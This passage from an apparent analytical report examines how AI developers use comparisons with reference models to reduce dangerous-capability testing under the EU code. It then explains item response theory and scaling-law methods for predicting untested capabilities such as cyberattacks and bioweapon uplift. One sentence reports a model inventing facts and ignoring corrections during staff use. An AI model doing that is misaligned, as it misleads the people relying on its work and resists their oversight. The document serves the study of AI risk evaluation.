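| The developer updates the Model Report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable | No regular update, provided the model has the status for every risk the developer has identified |
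| The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | No summary |

In return, the developer has to explain in the Model Report how both models meet their conditions. The table does not include the developer's own evaluations, and the chapter does not clearly waive them, although it mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment.

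Most of the exemptions reduce outside scrutiny. This saves effort when the argument is right, but outside evaluators are among the people most likely to notice when it is wrong, for instance when the new model has a skill that the light tests missed.

A reference can also lose its status, for example because a serious incident gives grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference that the target can match, or to do everything it had skipped. During that time, a separate rule still requires the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, or take other appropriate measures, once it finds the risk unacceptable. But the target can stay on the market with less testing for those six months, which is a long time when developers release models weeks apart.

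### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used the argument

The simplest case is a model that its developer considers weaker than the reference model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes a model built from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had tested and found to reach none of its capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. Because it considered Flash less capable, Google relied on the results for Pro and approved Flash for release. The card has no separate dangerous-capability scores for Flash, so readers have to take it largely on trust that Flash was weaker in the relevant areas.

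In September 2026, Google made a weaker claim about a newer model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes a model that performs better than Gemini 3.7 Flash in software engineering and in office work done as an agent. Google found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas its safety framework covers, though it did not call the model less capable. It concluded that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to reach a critical level. The card again gives no figures for this comparison.

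The reference model was already close to the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert threshold, an early warning set below that level, for both cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed it below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

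The reference model was so close to the threshold that the argument depends heavily on what Google counted as "material". Software engineering is also similar enough to cyberattack skills that a gain in one makes a gain in the other more likely. Google may well have had good evidence that the dangerous abilities had not improved, but publishing the scores would have been more convincing.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company's policy required a comprehensive assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met that description if it had either a gain on automated tests in risky areas equivalent to at least four times the effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation.

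Claude Opus 4.1 met neither criterion relative to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had assessed three months earlier. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests but no trials involving people, and governments did no new testing. Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4 (each ±0.09). It did better on one long virology task (0.86 against 0.84) and worse on another (0.67 against 0.72). It also solved 18 of 35 cyber challenges, two more than Opus 4. Both models had the same level of safeguards. The test results are reasonable evidence that the models were close in capability, and one would expect noise to produce a mix of small gains and losses.

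Anthropic has since changed the rule, which used to determine when it had to carry out a comprehensive assessment. By May 2026, its policy instead required it to publish an analysis of a model's risks if the model was "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks".

Anthropic made this argument for Opus 4.8, whose scores were mixed. Mythos Preview had been through expert testing and trials with human participants. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, because it did not consider the model an advance on Mythos Preview. For chemical weapons, it ran no expert testing and relied mainly on the biology results and one organic chemistry test.

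Most results supported the claim that Opus 4.8 was no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4.8 scored 0.470 and Mythos Preview 0.574. Opus 4.8 did worse on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. But it scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the tests for weapons-related abilities.

In the first of these tests, a model designs DNA fragments that must get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to its grading script, which it believes wrongly penalised a reasonable approach Mythos Preview used. That may be right, but if Mythos Preview's score is wrong, the test cannot show whether Opus 4.8 is stronger or weaker. Anthropic could have regraded Mythos Preview's answers and reported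 the result. It noted that it does not rely on this test for its threshold decisions.

The other exception was a task in which models predict how well RNA sequences work. Across all the sequences, Opus 4.8's ranking was slightly more accurate than Mythos Preview's (their correlations with the true order were 0.786 and 0.768). Anthropic argued that only the best sequences matter in practice, since those are the ones somebody would make, and added an analysis of the top 5%. Within that group, Opus 4.8's correlation was −0.029 and Mythos Preview's was 0.214.

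The argument about the best sequences is sensible, but an analysis that a developer adds after seeing an unwelcome result is weaker evidence than one it planned in advance, because the developer can often find a way to divide the data that favours the expected answer. Under the EU's conditions, Anthropic would also have had to argue that both exceptions were minor gains that did not materially increase the risk.

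To assess how far Opus 4.8 could automate AI research, Anthropic compared it with other models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between its predecessor Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3). Anthropic based the score on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. It also reviewed about 5,600 sessions of staff using the model and collected examples of the model inventing facts and ignoring corrections. These examples make the comparison stronger than the index alone does, because they help show whether Opus 4.8 fails for the same reasons as earlier models.

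### How small gains add up

A developer that accepts a small gain with each new model can end up accepting a large gain overall. Suppose a fully tested model scores 60 on a light test, and the developer accepts any new model that scores at most 3 points higher than the last. If it releases five more models and each gains 3 points, the fifth will score 75, which is 15 points above the fully tested model.

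| Release | Score | Gain on the previous release | Gain on the last fully tested model | Decision if the developer uses the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 3 | Accept |
| 2 | 66 | 3 | 6 | Assess in full |
| 3 | 69 | 3 | 3 | Accept |
| 4 | 72 | 3 | 6 | Assess in full |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 3 | Accept if release 4 was acceptable |

If the developer compares each model with its immediate predecessor, all five pass without a full assessment, even though the last is 15 points above the only fully tested model. If it instead compares each model with the last fully tested one, it has to assess only the second and fourth releases in full, which still saves most of the effort.

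Suppose the danger threshold corresponds to a score of 70. Under the chain of comparisons, the developer passes it at the fourth release without any warning, while the other method triggers a full assessment of that release. But even the better method fails if the tolerated gain is larger than the gap between the reference model's score and the threshold. If the threshold were 68, the developer would accept the third release, which scored 69, because it gained only 3 points on a reference that was 2 points below the threshold. The same problem could arise with a reference like Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had already set off two alerts.

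Google avoided a chain of comparisons for another of its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a small, cheap model that Google built from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It scored 54.2% on a coding benchmark, up from its parent's 38.3%, and 54.0% on a test of work in a computer terminal, up from 31.0%. Google based its safety argument on a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of the parent, because Pro was more capable and Google had tested it directly for dangerous capabilities. A fully assessed model is a better starting point for a claim about acceptable risk than the most closely related model, even though the latter is often the best guide to how a new model behaves.

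Anthropic's 2025 rule also guarded against drift, because it compared each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. Its clause on six months of accumulated improvements covered slower drift, in which better prompts and tools make an existing model more capable. Anthropic's May 2026 wording seems less protective. If a short comparative analysis counts as a public analysis of risks, then each release that gets one becomes part of the standard for the next, and a series of small gains might never be "significant". This did not happen with Opus 4.8, because its reference model had been through the full set of tests.

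The EU's code probably blocks such chains too. A model that skipped part of the full assessment has arguably not completed it and so should not qualify as the reference for another model. But the European Commission does not state this outright, and a developer could read the allowance for minor gains more generously.

### Equal capability with unequal risk

Even if the target is exactly as capable as the reference, it can be more dangerous because more people have access to it or because its safeguards are weaker. A rough way to see this is to multiply three numbers:

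successful misuse attempts = users × share who attempt misuse × share of attempts that get past the safeguards.

In an invented example, a reference model has 5,000 users, of whom 1 in 10,000 attempts serious misuse, and its safeguards let through 10% of attempts, so the expected number that get through is 0.05. An equally capable target model has 5 million users, the same rate of misuse, and safeguards that let through only 1% of attempts. The expected number is then 5, a hundred times as many. Real misuse will not grow in proportion to the number of users, because vetting keeps out some attackers and others would get access anyway. But a finding that the reference model's risk was acceptable depends on that model's own users and safeguards. The European Commission lists both the release strategy and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk.

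Opus 4.8 is a real example. It was publicly available and Mythos Preview was not, so the argument that a weaker model adds little does not apply to members of the public, who could not have used the stronger model instead. Anthropic recognised part of this problem in its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It added two ways the wider release could lead to harm, which were that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. It also noted that it is much less able to monitor a model's use by other organisations than its use inside the company.

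For these two risks, Anthropic instead compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, its most capable generally available model until then, and concluded that the gain in capability was too small to raise the risk significantly. A developer can sensibly use one reference model for capability and another for the conditions of release, as long as it checks the new model against both.

The same step is less reassuring about cyberattacks. In the Firefox test without safeguards, Opus 4.8 produced a working attack in 8.8% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. With safeguards on, neither model succeeded, and on CyberGym the safeguards cut Opus 4.8's success rate from 78.8% to 1.0%, below Opus 4.7's 7.1%. The public therefore had access to a model that was less useful for these attacks than its predecessor with safeguards on, but considerably more useful without them. Whether Opus 4.8 was as safe as Opus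 4.7 in this respect depended on how well its safeguards would withstand someone determined to get past them, which a comparison of capabilities cannot show.

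## Placing models on one scale of ability

The comparisons so far worked because evaluators had run the same tests on both models. Often the models have only a few tests in common, for example because evaluators ran an old test on the reference models and a newer one on the target. Item response theory, which grew out of psychology and educational testing, uses the shared tests to put all the models and tasks on a single scale.

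### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version gives each model a number for its ability and each task a number for its difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. One and two units below, the figures are 27% and 12%. An evaluator can also run the formula backwards and get the gap from a success rate p:

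ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is enough to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model X solves 90% of an easy set of tasks and 50% of a medium set, while model Y solves 73% of the medium set and 27% of a hard one. Set the medium tasks' difficulty at 0. X's ability is then 0 and Y's is 1. The hard tasks are one unit above Y, so their difficulty is 2. X never took the hard set, but the formula predicts it would solve about 12% of those tasks.

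Systems with different abilities can get the same raw score if they take tasks of different difficulty. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a system with ability 2 takes only tasks of difficulty 1, and a system with ability −0.5 takes only tasks of difficulty −1.5. Both score 73%, although their abilities are 2.5 units apart.

Only the medium set links X and Y, so any error there shifts everything on one side of it. Matching test conditions therefore matters even more than in a direct comparison. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older model, LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another. That is a difference of about 0.6 units on the scale above. If evaluators had tested X in one of those harnesses and Y in the other, they would have misplaced the two models relative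 to each other by that much, and the prediction for X on the hard set would also have been wrong.

### Tasks that separate models sharply

Some tasks separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter version of the formula therefore adds a slope for each task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if the slope is 2, 73% if it is 1, and 62% if it is 0.5. A low slope often means that success depends partly on something other than the ability the rest of the test measures. A third parameter can account for guessing on multiple-choice questions, where even a very weak model gets some answers right.

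Extra parameters improve the fit to existing data but are harder to estimate reliably. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions to the results of about 100 models on translated benchmarks and measured how well the question rankings agreed across languages, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For maths problems in 11 languages, the two-parameter version scored 0.53 on difficulty but only 0.19 on slope. This is only indirect evidence about new models, because translation changes a question more than switching AI models does. Still, it is a reason for evaluators with few results to prefer the one-parameter version, or at least to avoid predictions that depend on a slope estimated from a handful of models.

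Dhar and colleagues also checked which questions became harder or easier in translation. To do this, they lined up each language's scale with the English one using anchor items, the questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. Evaluators could use the same check to compare two groups of models. If a task is much easier for one developer's models than their results on the anchor items predict, it may have leaked into their training data.

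### Fitting the scale

In the example with X and Y, each number followed directly from the one before. With dozens of models and thousands of tasks, the results are never perfectly consistent, so a computer looks for the values that fit them best overall.

1. List every result as a model, a task, and a success or failure, leaving untested pairs blank.
2. Start with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
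3. Use the formula to calculate how probable each recorded result was.
4. Adjust the abilities, difficulties and slopes to make the recorded results more probable as a whole. The usual measure is the sum of ln P over the successes and ln(1 − P) over the failures.
5. Repeat until further adjustments no longer help.

The blanks add nothing to the sum, so nobody has to guess what a model would have scored on a task it skipped.

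The results cannot determine where the scale's zero is, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. In the two-parameter version, the results cannot determine the unit either, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The evaluator has to choose both, for example by giving one test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An ability of 0.85 therefore has no meaning outside the fit it came from, and evaluators can compare it with an ability from another fit only after using shared models or tasks to put both on the same scale.

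Estimating the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together also has a statistical flaw. Every new model adds another unknown ability, so the difficulty estimates don't converge on the true values however many models the evaluator includes. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses a different method on MMLU's 14,042 questions for this reason. The usual remedy is to assume that the abilities follow a distribution, typically a bell curve.

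That assumption pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for models with few results. If a model solves 7 of 10 tasks of difficulty 0, that result alone gives an ability of 0.85. With a bell curve centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate falls to about 0.58. This is sensible for an ordinary model, since an unusually high score on ten tasks is often partly luck. But evaluators usually have good reason to think a new frontier model is well above average, in which case the adjustment underestimates its ability. They can reduce the problem by centring the curve on recent models from the same developer.

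### When models skip the hard tests

Kang used simulations to measure how misleading an average of the available scores can be. In one simulation, eight invented security products faced six kinds of attack, from simple port scans to operations by nation-states. Scores were missing for a third of the product-attack pairs, and one weak product had faced only easy attacks. Kang ranked the products by average score and by a two-parameter fit, then compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.81 for the averages and 1.00 for the fit. The averages placed one product that had mostly faced sophisticated attacks fifth instead of second, and one with easier tests first instead of third.

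Kang then varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty. When the gaps depended on how hard the tests were, the correlation for the averages fell as low as 0.24, with 70% of the results missing and a difficulty range of five units. When the gaps were random, it never fell below 0.77. The correlation for the fitted scale stayed at 0.993 or above throughout.

Those last figures are probably better than real tests would produce. Kang generated the data with the same two-parameter formula that the fitting method assumes, and acknowledges that this favours the method. Each product also had hundreds of trials on each kind of attack, while an evaluator of a real model may have one attempt at each of 40 tasks. The simulations are good evidence that averages can be badly wrong, but much weaker evidence of how well a fitted scale would do on messy results.

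*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real models. It fitted a two-parameter scale to several benchmarks with only 51% of the combinations filled in. When it removed a further 70% of the results and fitted the scale again, the new ranking of the models correlated at 0.98 with the old one. The tasks' difficulties were slightly less stable, at 0.94. But it removed results at random, and Kang found that averages also did least harm in that case.

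In practice, results are often missing for a reason. If a developer skips a hard test because it is expensive, the fitted scale can account for the gap, provided other models have taken the test. But if the developer runs several hard tests and publishes only the ones on which the model did well, the published results will be better than the model's ability would predict, and the fit cannot account for the unpublished ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI therefore treats the reason for missing results as a factor in choosing a method. Published results may also understate a dangerous capability, since a developer has little to gain from publishing its model's best attack.

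### Epoch's index of whole benchmarks

Item response theory normally needs the result of every task, and developers often publish only one score per benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same idea to these whole-benchmark scores. It compares a model's capability to a chess player's rating and a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their equation is the two-parameter formula with a benchmark in place of a task:

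score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The dataset contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they do little to link the tests together. The fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scale's zero and unit are set by WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, whose difficulty is fixed at 0 and slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index uses the same method but rescales the numbers.

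Ho and colleagues checked their scale against a measure outside the benchmarks, METR's time horizons. The combined capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same comparison, and their median was 62%. The combined score therefore predicted this outside test better than a typical benchmark did, which is encouraging for predicting expensive tests from cheap ones.

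The method's most obvious weakness is that it gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues say plainly that one number can't capture a model's ability, but they use it because it is simple. Their predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An evaluator who used the index to predict cyber test scores would probably make similar errors for models from a developer that concentrates on code.

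A single number may be even less adequate for some safety tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted scales to 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These benchmarks mostly measure a model's habits, which tend to rise together less than its abilities do. A test that mixes habits and abilities, such as a weapons test on which the model sometimes refuses, may also need more than one number.

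Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, a less obvious weakness that matters more for dangerous capabilities. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores are close to zero, which makes it difficult to tell a hard test from an extremely hard one. The tests closest to a danger threshold tend to be new and hard. If the method overestimates the difficulty of such a test, it will predict too low a score for a strong new model.

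Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with other models on its own version of Epoch's index. Using 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25 makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large (the square root of 25/11), if the evaluations are about equally informative and their errors are independent.

A small difference on such an index can also correspond to a very large one on a particular task. Mythos Preview was only 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index, but far ahead in the Firefox test. A two-parameter curve drawn through the results of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would have predicted that Mythos Preview produced working attacks in 86% of trials, compared with the actual 70.8%. That is too high, but much closer than a prediction that the two models would be about equally good at writing attacks. Three models from one developer are a weak basis for a curve. The index also measured something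 related to the task in this case, so I expect it to do worse at predicting performance on laboratory work.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

A number such as 2.65 is hard for a decision-maker to interpret, so Liu and colleagues relate difficulty to the time a skilled person needs for the task. For METR's 170 software and research tasks, they plot the logarithm of the human working time, which METR had collected, against each task's fitted difficulty. The points lie close to a straight line, which accounts for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder takes a person roughly five times as long.

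Ability on this kind of scale is a logarithm of the odds of success, so if those odds have grown exponentially over the years, ability has grown linearly. METR had found that the length of task models can complete was also growing exponentially, which means its logarithm was growing linearly. The logarithm of task length should therefore rise in a straight line with ability, and with difficulty, which is on the same scale.

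Once they had the line, Liu and colleagues could estimate how long humans would take on tasks that nobody had timed, using only which models had solved them. They checked this on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises that records how long the first human team took to solve each one. For 92.3% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and twice the recorded time. Two leading language models also guessed the times from the task descriptions, but their guesses were less accurate and usually too long. The estimates from the line accounted for only 45% of the variation in the recorded times, so they describe a whole set of tasks better than any single task.

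The Cybench check also left out every task that no model had solved. There was no good way to include them, because when every model fails a task, the results show only that it is too hard for the best model. Leaving these tasks out matters little for ordinary benchmarking, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities may care most about them. The evaluator would have to estimate their difficulty from people who have done them or by breaking them into parts that some models can solve.

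The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's index had Gemini 3 Pro on top. They suggest that the rankings differ because they use different mixes of tests. If two reasonable scales rank a pair of models differently, an evaluator should be wary of any conclusion that depends on which model is stronger.

### How many models the scale needs

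AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, whereas school exams have thousands of candidates and perhaps 50 questions. The models also tend to come in clusters, with several close relatives at each level. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how these features affect the estimates. They simulated new results using task properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and compared four fitting tools under 18,000 sets of conditions.

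The traditional tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. Many AI researchers instead use faster tools, which could handle these benchmarks but gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Adding questions makes the estimate of each model's ability more precise, but it does not solve this problem, because estimating each question's difficulty more precisely requires more models.

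With enough models, estimates of question difficulty can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports a correlation of 0.992 between the difficulties estimated from two random halves of a set of 1,000 leaderboard entries. But those entries came from only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. Some closely related models probably ended up in both halves, which would make the correlation higher than it would be for a more varied set of models.

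Nobody has results from 1,000 models on a costly attack exercise. Evaluators with results from a dozen models can estimate one average difficulty for the whole set of exercises, which takes far fewer results than estimating a difficulty and a slope for each exercise. They can also leave out each reference model in turn and see how much the estimate changes. The range of the reference models' abilities matters as much as the number of models. Ten models that all complete 2% of the exercises give little information about how capable a model must be to complete half of them, and an evaluator would learn more by replacing a few with models that complete 20% or 40%.

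### A first prediction for model T

In this invented example, model T solved 28 of the 40 short tasks, A solved 20 and B solved 25. C solves 72.5% on a single attempt, as before. A, B and C are the reference models, which have also taken the long attack exercises. The example uses the one-parameter formula, so the slope is 1, and the short tasks' difficulty is set at 0.

| Model | Short tasks solved | Ability | Long exercises completed | Difficulty this implies for the long exercises |
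|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 12% | 1.99 |
| B | 62.5% | 0.51 | 18% | 2.03 |
| C | 72.5% | 0.97 | 26% | 2.02 |
| T | 70% | 0.85 | Not tested | |

The references agree that the long exercises have a difficulty of about 2 (real results would not agree so neatly). T's ability is

ln(28 / 12) ≈ 0.85,

with a standard error of

1 / √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35.

The standard error is smallest when a model solves about half the tasks, which helps in choosing further tests. If T had solved 38 of the 40, the standard error would have been about 0.73, because a nearly saturated test gives little information about how far a model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty.

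T's predicted success rate on the long exercises is

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.85 − 2))) ≈ 24%.

A 95% interval for T's ability runs from 0.17 to 1.52, which corresponds to success rates from 14% to 38%. T would need an ability of 2 to reach the 50% threshold. A model with that ability would normally solve about 35 of the short tasks, so on these assumptions T is very probably below the threshold.

The central prediction doesn't depend much on the formula. T's ability is between B's and C's, and a straight line between their results would also give about 24%. This is reassuring because the 40 short tasks can't all be equally difficult. If they were, C would have solved about 15 of them in all three attempts, but it solved 24. A proper fit would give each task its own difficulty and change all four models' abilities, but T would still be between B and C.

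The top of the interval is less reliable because the 38% comes from extending the curve to an ability of 1.52, well above that of C, the last reference model. If the curve were twice as steep from C onwards, the figure would be 52%.

The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the difficulty of the long exercises, which the evaluator estimated from three models. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the interval for T would widen to between 11% and 44%.

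It also assumes that the 40 tasks are independent, so that once the model's ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. Real tasks are often not independent, because several of them use the same program or depend on the same trick. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such dependence in the results of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. In the extreme case, T's 40 tasks might be ten problems in four versions each, and T might have solved all four versions of seven problems and none of the other three. Its score would still be 28, but the evaluator would have only ten independent results. The standard error would double to 0.69, and the interval would run from 8% to 55%, which includes the threshold.

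These corrections don't account for the possibility that the relationship between ability and performance on the long exercises is different for T than for A, B and C. T might be unusually good at keeping track of a long attack, just as Claude models were better at coding than their overall capability suggested. The evaluator has to allow separately for this transfer error, which more short tasks would not reduce.

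The interval also depends on T's 28 successes being a fair measure of what it can do. If a better harness let T solve 34 of the short tasks, its estimated ability would be 1.73 and its predicted success rate on the long exercises would be 43%, even if the harness made those exercises no easier. The harness would probably help with the long exercises too, and evaluators would then need to rerun A, B and C with it to estimate how difficult those exercises were.

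## Predicting a dangerous capability that was not tested

The prediction for the invented model T used results on short cyber tasks to estimate performance on long ones. Evaluators often have less relevant evidence. Developers publish scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding when they release a model, but there may be no results for cyberattacks or laboratory work. An evaluator can still make a prediction if other models have results on both the general tests and the dangerous-capability tests, but it rests on more assumptions.

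### What the prediction assumes

The first assumption is that a few underlying abilities drive most test scores. If so, any broad set of tests will reveal those abilities, and it matters little which ones the target model has taken. The second assumption is that the dangerous skill depends on those abilities in the target as it did in the reference models. This transfer assumption can fail even when the first assumption holds.

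Evaluators can check the first assumption by looking at existing scores. They can check the second among the reference models, for example by leaving one out and predicting its result from the others, but the only real check for the target model is to run the missing test.

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves as its developer uses more computing power to train it. Researchers normally find one by training several models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses models that other people had already trained and released. Its method has five steps.

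1. **Make a table of scores.** Each row is a model and each column an ordinary benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families (a family is a set of models of different sizes trained by the same recipe). Their eight benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and several languages.
2. **Reduce the columns to a few numbers.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an overall average, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.
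3. **Compare the components with training compute.** Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount.
4. **Fit a curve to the wanted task.** Using the reference models that have taken the task, find the weights a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best fit

   success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))),

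   where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three components. This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, but the abilities come from other tests.
5. **Predict the target.** Calculate its components from its ordinary scores, with the same weights as before, and put them into the formula.

The third step shows that the components grow with training in a regular way, which supports the idea that they measure something real. The prediction does not need this step, which is useful because developers of leading models seldom say how much computing power they used. Ruan and colleagues could therefore include GPT-4 without knowing how much computing power its training took.

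The researchers tested the method by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the performance of 30 stronger ones. On some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, models had seemed to improve suddenly at a certain size. Predictions of this improvement were much more accurate when based on the components than when based on training compute. In May 2024, the researchers also published their fitted curves so that they could not adjust them later. By September they had checked 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the predictions remained accurate.

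The test closest to a dangerous capability involved agents, models that take many actions in a row. Ruan and colleagues used scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict results on two collections of agent tasks, and the predictions for the strongest models were close. Programming scores had a large weight in both sets of predictions, which is plausible because the tasks involve issuing commands to a computer.

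This is encouraging, but there were only three such predictions: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection, and GPT-4 on the other. Each prediction was for an average over varied tasks, where an overestimate on one task can cancel an underestimate on another. Errors would not cancel in this way for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out one particular kind of attack. The strongest models were also beyond the range of the references, which is another source of error.

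### When the references cannot show which ability matters

Suppose the invented model T had never taken the 40 short cyber tasks, and the evaluator had only its scores on science questions and coding problems. Models A, B and C have been tested on the same questions and problems, and also on the long attack exercises.

| Model | Science | Coding | Combined score | Long exercises completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
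| A | 60% | 40% | 140 | 12% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 165 | 18% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 190 | 26% |
| T | 80% | 50% | 180 | Not tested |

The combined score is the science score plus twice the coding score. Principal component analysis would give these weights, because coding scores vary twice as much as science scores among the three references. This one component accounts for all the variation between A, B and C, so the first assumption holds perfectly among them.

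The second assumption is the problem. From A to B to C, both scores rise in equal steps, and the log-odds of completing a long exercise rise in nearly equal steps (−1.99, −1.52 and −1.05). A curve based on the science score, the coding score or the combined score would therefore fit the references equally well. But the three curves give different predictions for T because it is much better at science than at coding.

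| What the long exercises depend on | Prediction for T |
|---|---|
| Coding only | 18% |
| Combined score | 23% |
| Science only | 48% |

The last figure is just below the 50% threshold. Fitting the curve more carefully would not settle the matter, because A, B and C provide no information about a model with T's mix of strengths. Adding ten more references like them would not help either.

One reference model with a different pattern of scores could help a lot. Suppose model D scores 75% on science and 40% on coding. D should complete about 12% of the long exercises if they depend only on coding, and about 36% if they depend only on science. A result near either figure would rule out one of the extreme predictions for T, provided T resembles D in whatever else affects performance on the exercises.

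The scores of real references don't usually follow such a neat pattern, but they tend to rise together, which creates a milder version of the same problem. Ruan and colleagues included models that specialise in code, which gave their data some of the variety that A, B and C lack. They also developed a way to choose a few model families that cover the range of abilities well. Twelve models chosen this way gave predictions about as good overall as the full set of 47.

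### The structured capabilities model

Principal component analysis treats all variation in scores as if it came from ability. If some models handle a benchmark's unusual answer format badly, the effect on their scores distorts the ability estimates and the predictions based on them. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) proposes a structured capabilities model that separates ability from such effects. It also explicitly accounts for each AI model's size, because Kearns suspected that the first principal component was largely a stand-in for size.

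The model has two parts:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + a part that size does not explain

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + an error specific to that test

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a capability. The adjustment puts each score on a log-odds scale and allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Each test has its own error term, so a quirk of one benchmark no longer has to count as an ability.

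Kearns compared the methods on 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of reasoning problems, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. For each set, he estimated five capabilities from scores on the other 18 sets, fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that set, and used it to predict the top 20%. This resembles an evaluator's position, since the models with the highest scores are the ones to worry about.

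| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, so they are mainly useful for comparing the methods with one another. Both methods that use other test results did far better than size alone. The new model's advantage over the scaling law is much less certain. Its average error was 22% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). It did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and if each method were equally likely to do better on any set, it would do at least that well about 18% of the time. About 70% of the improvement in the average came from a single set, about the order in which events happen, where both methods did badly but the scaling law did worse.

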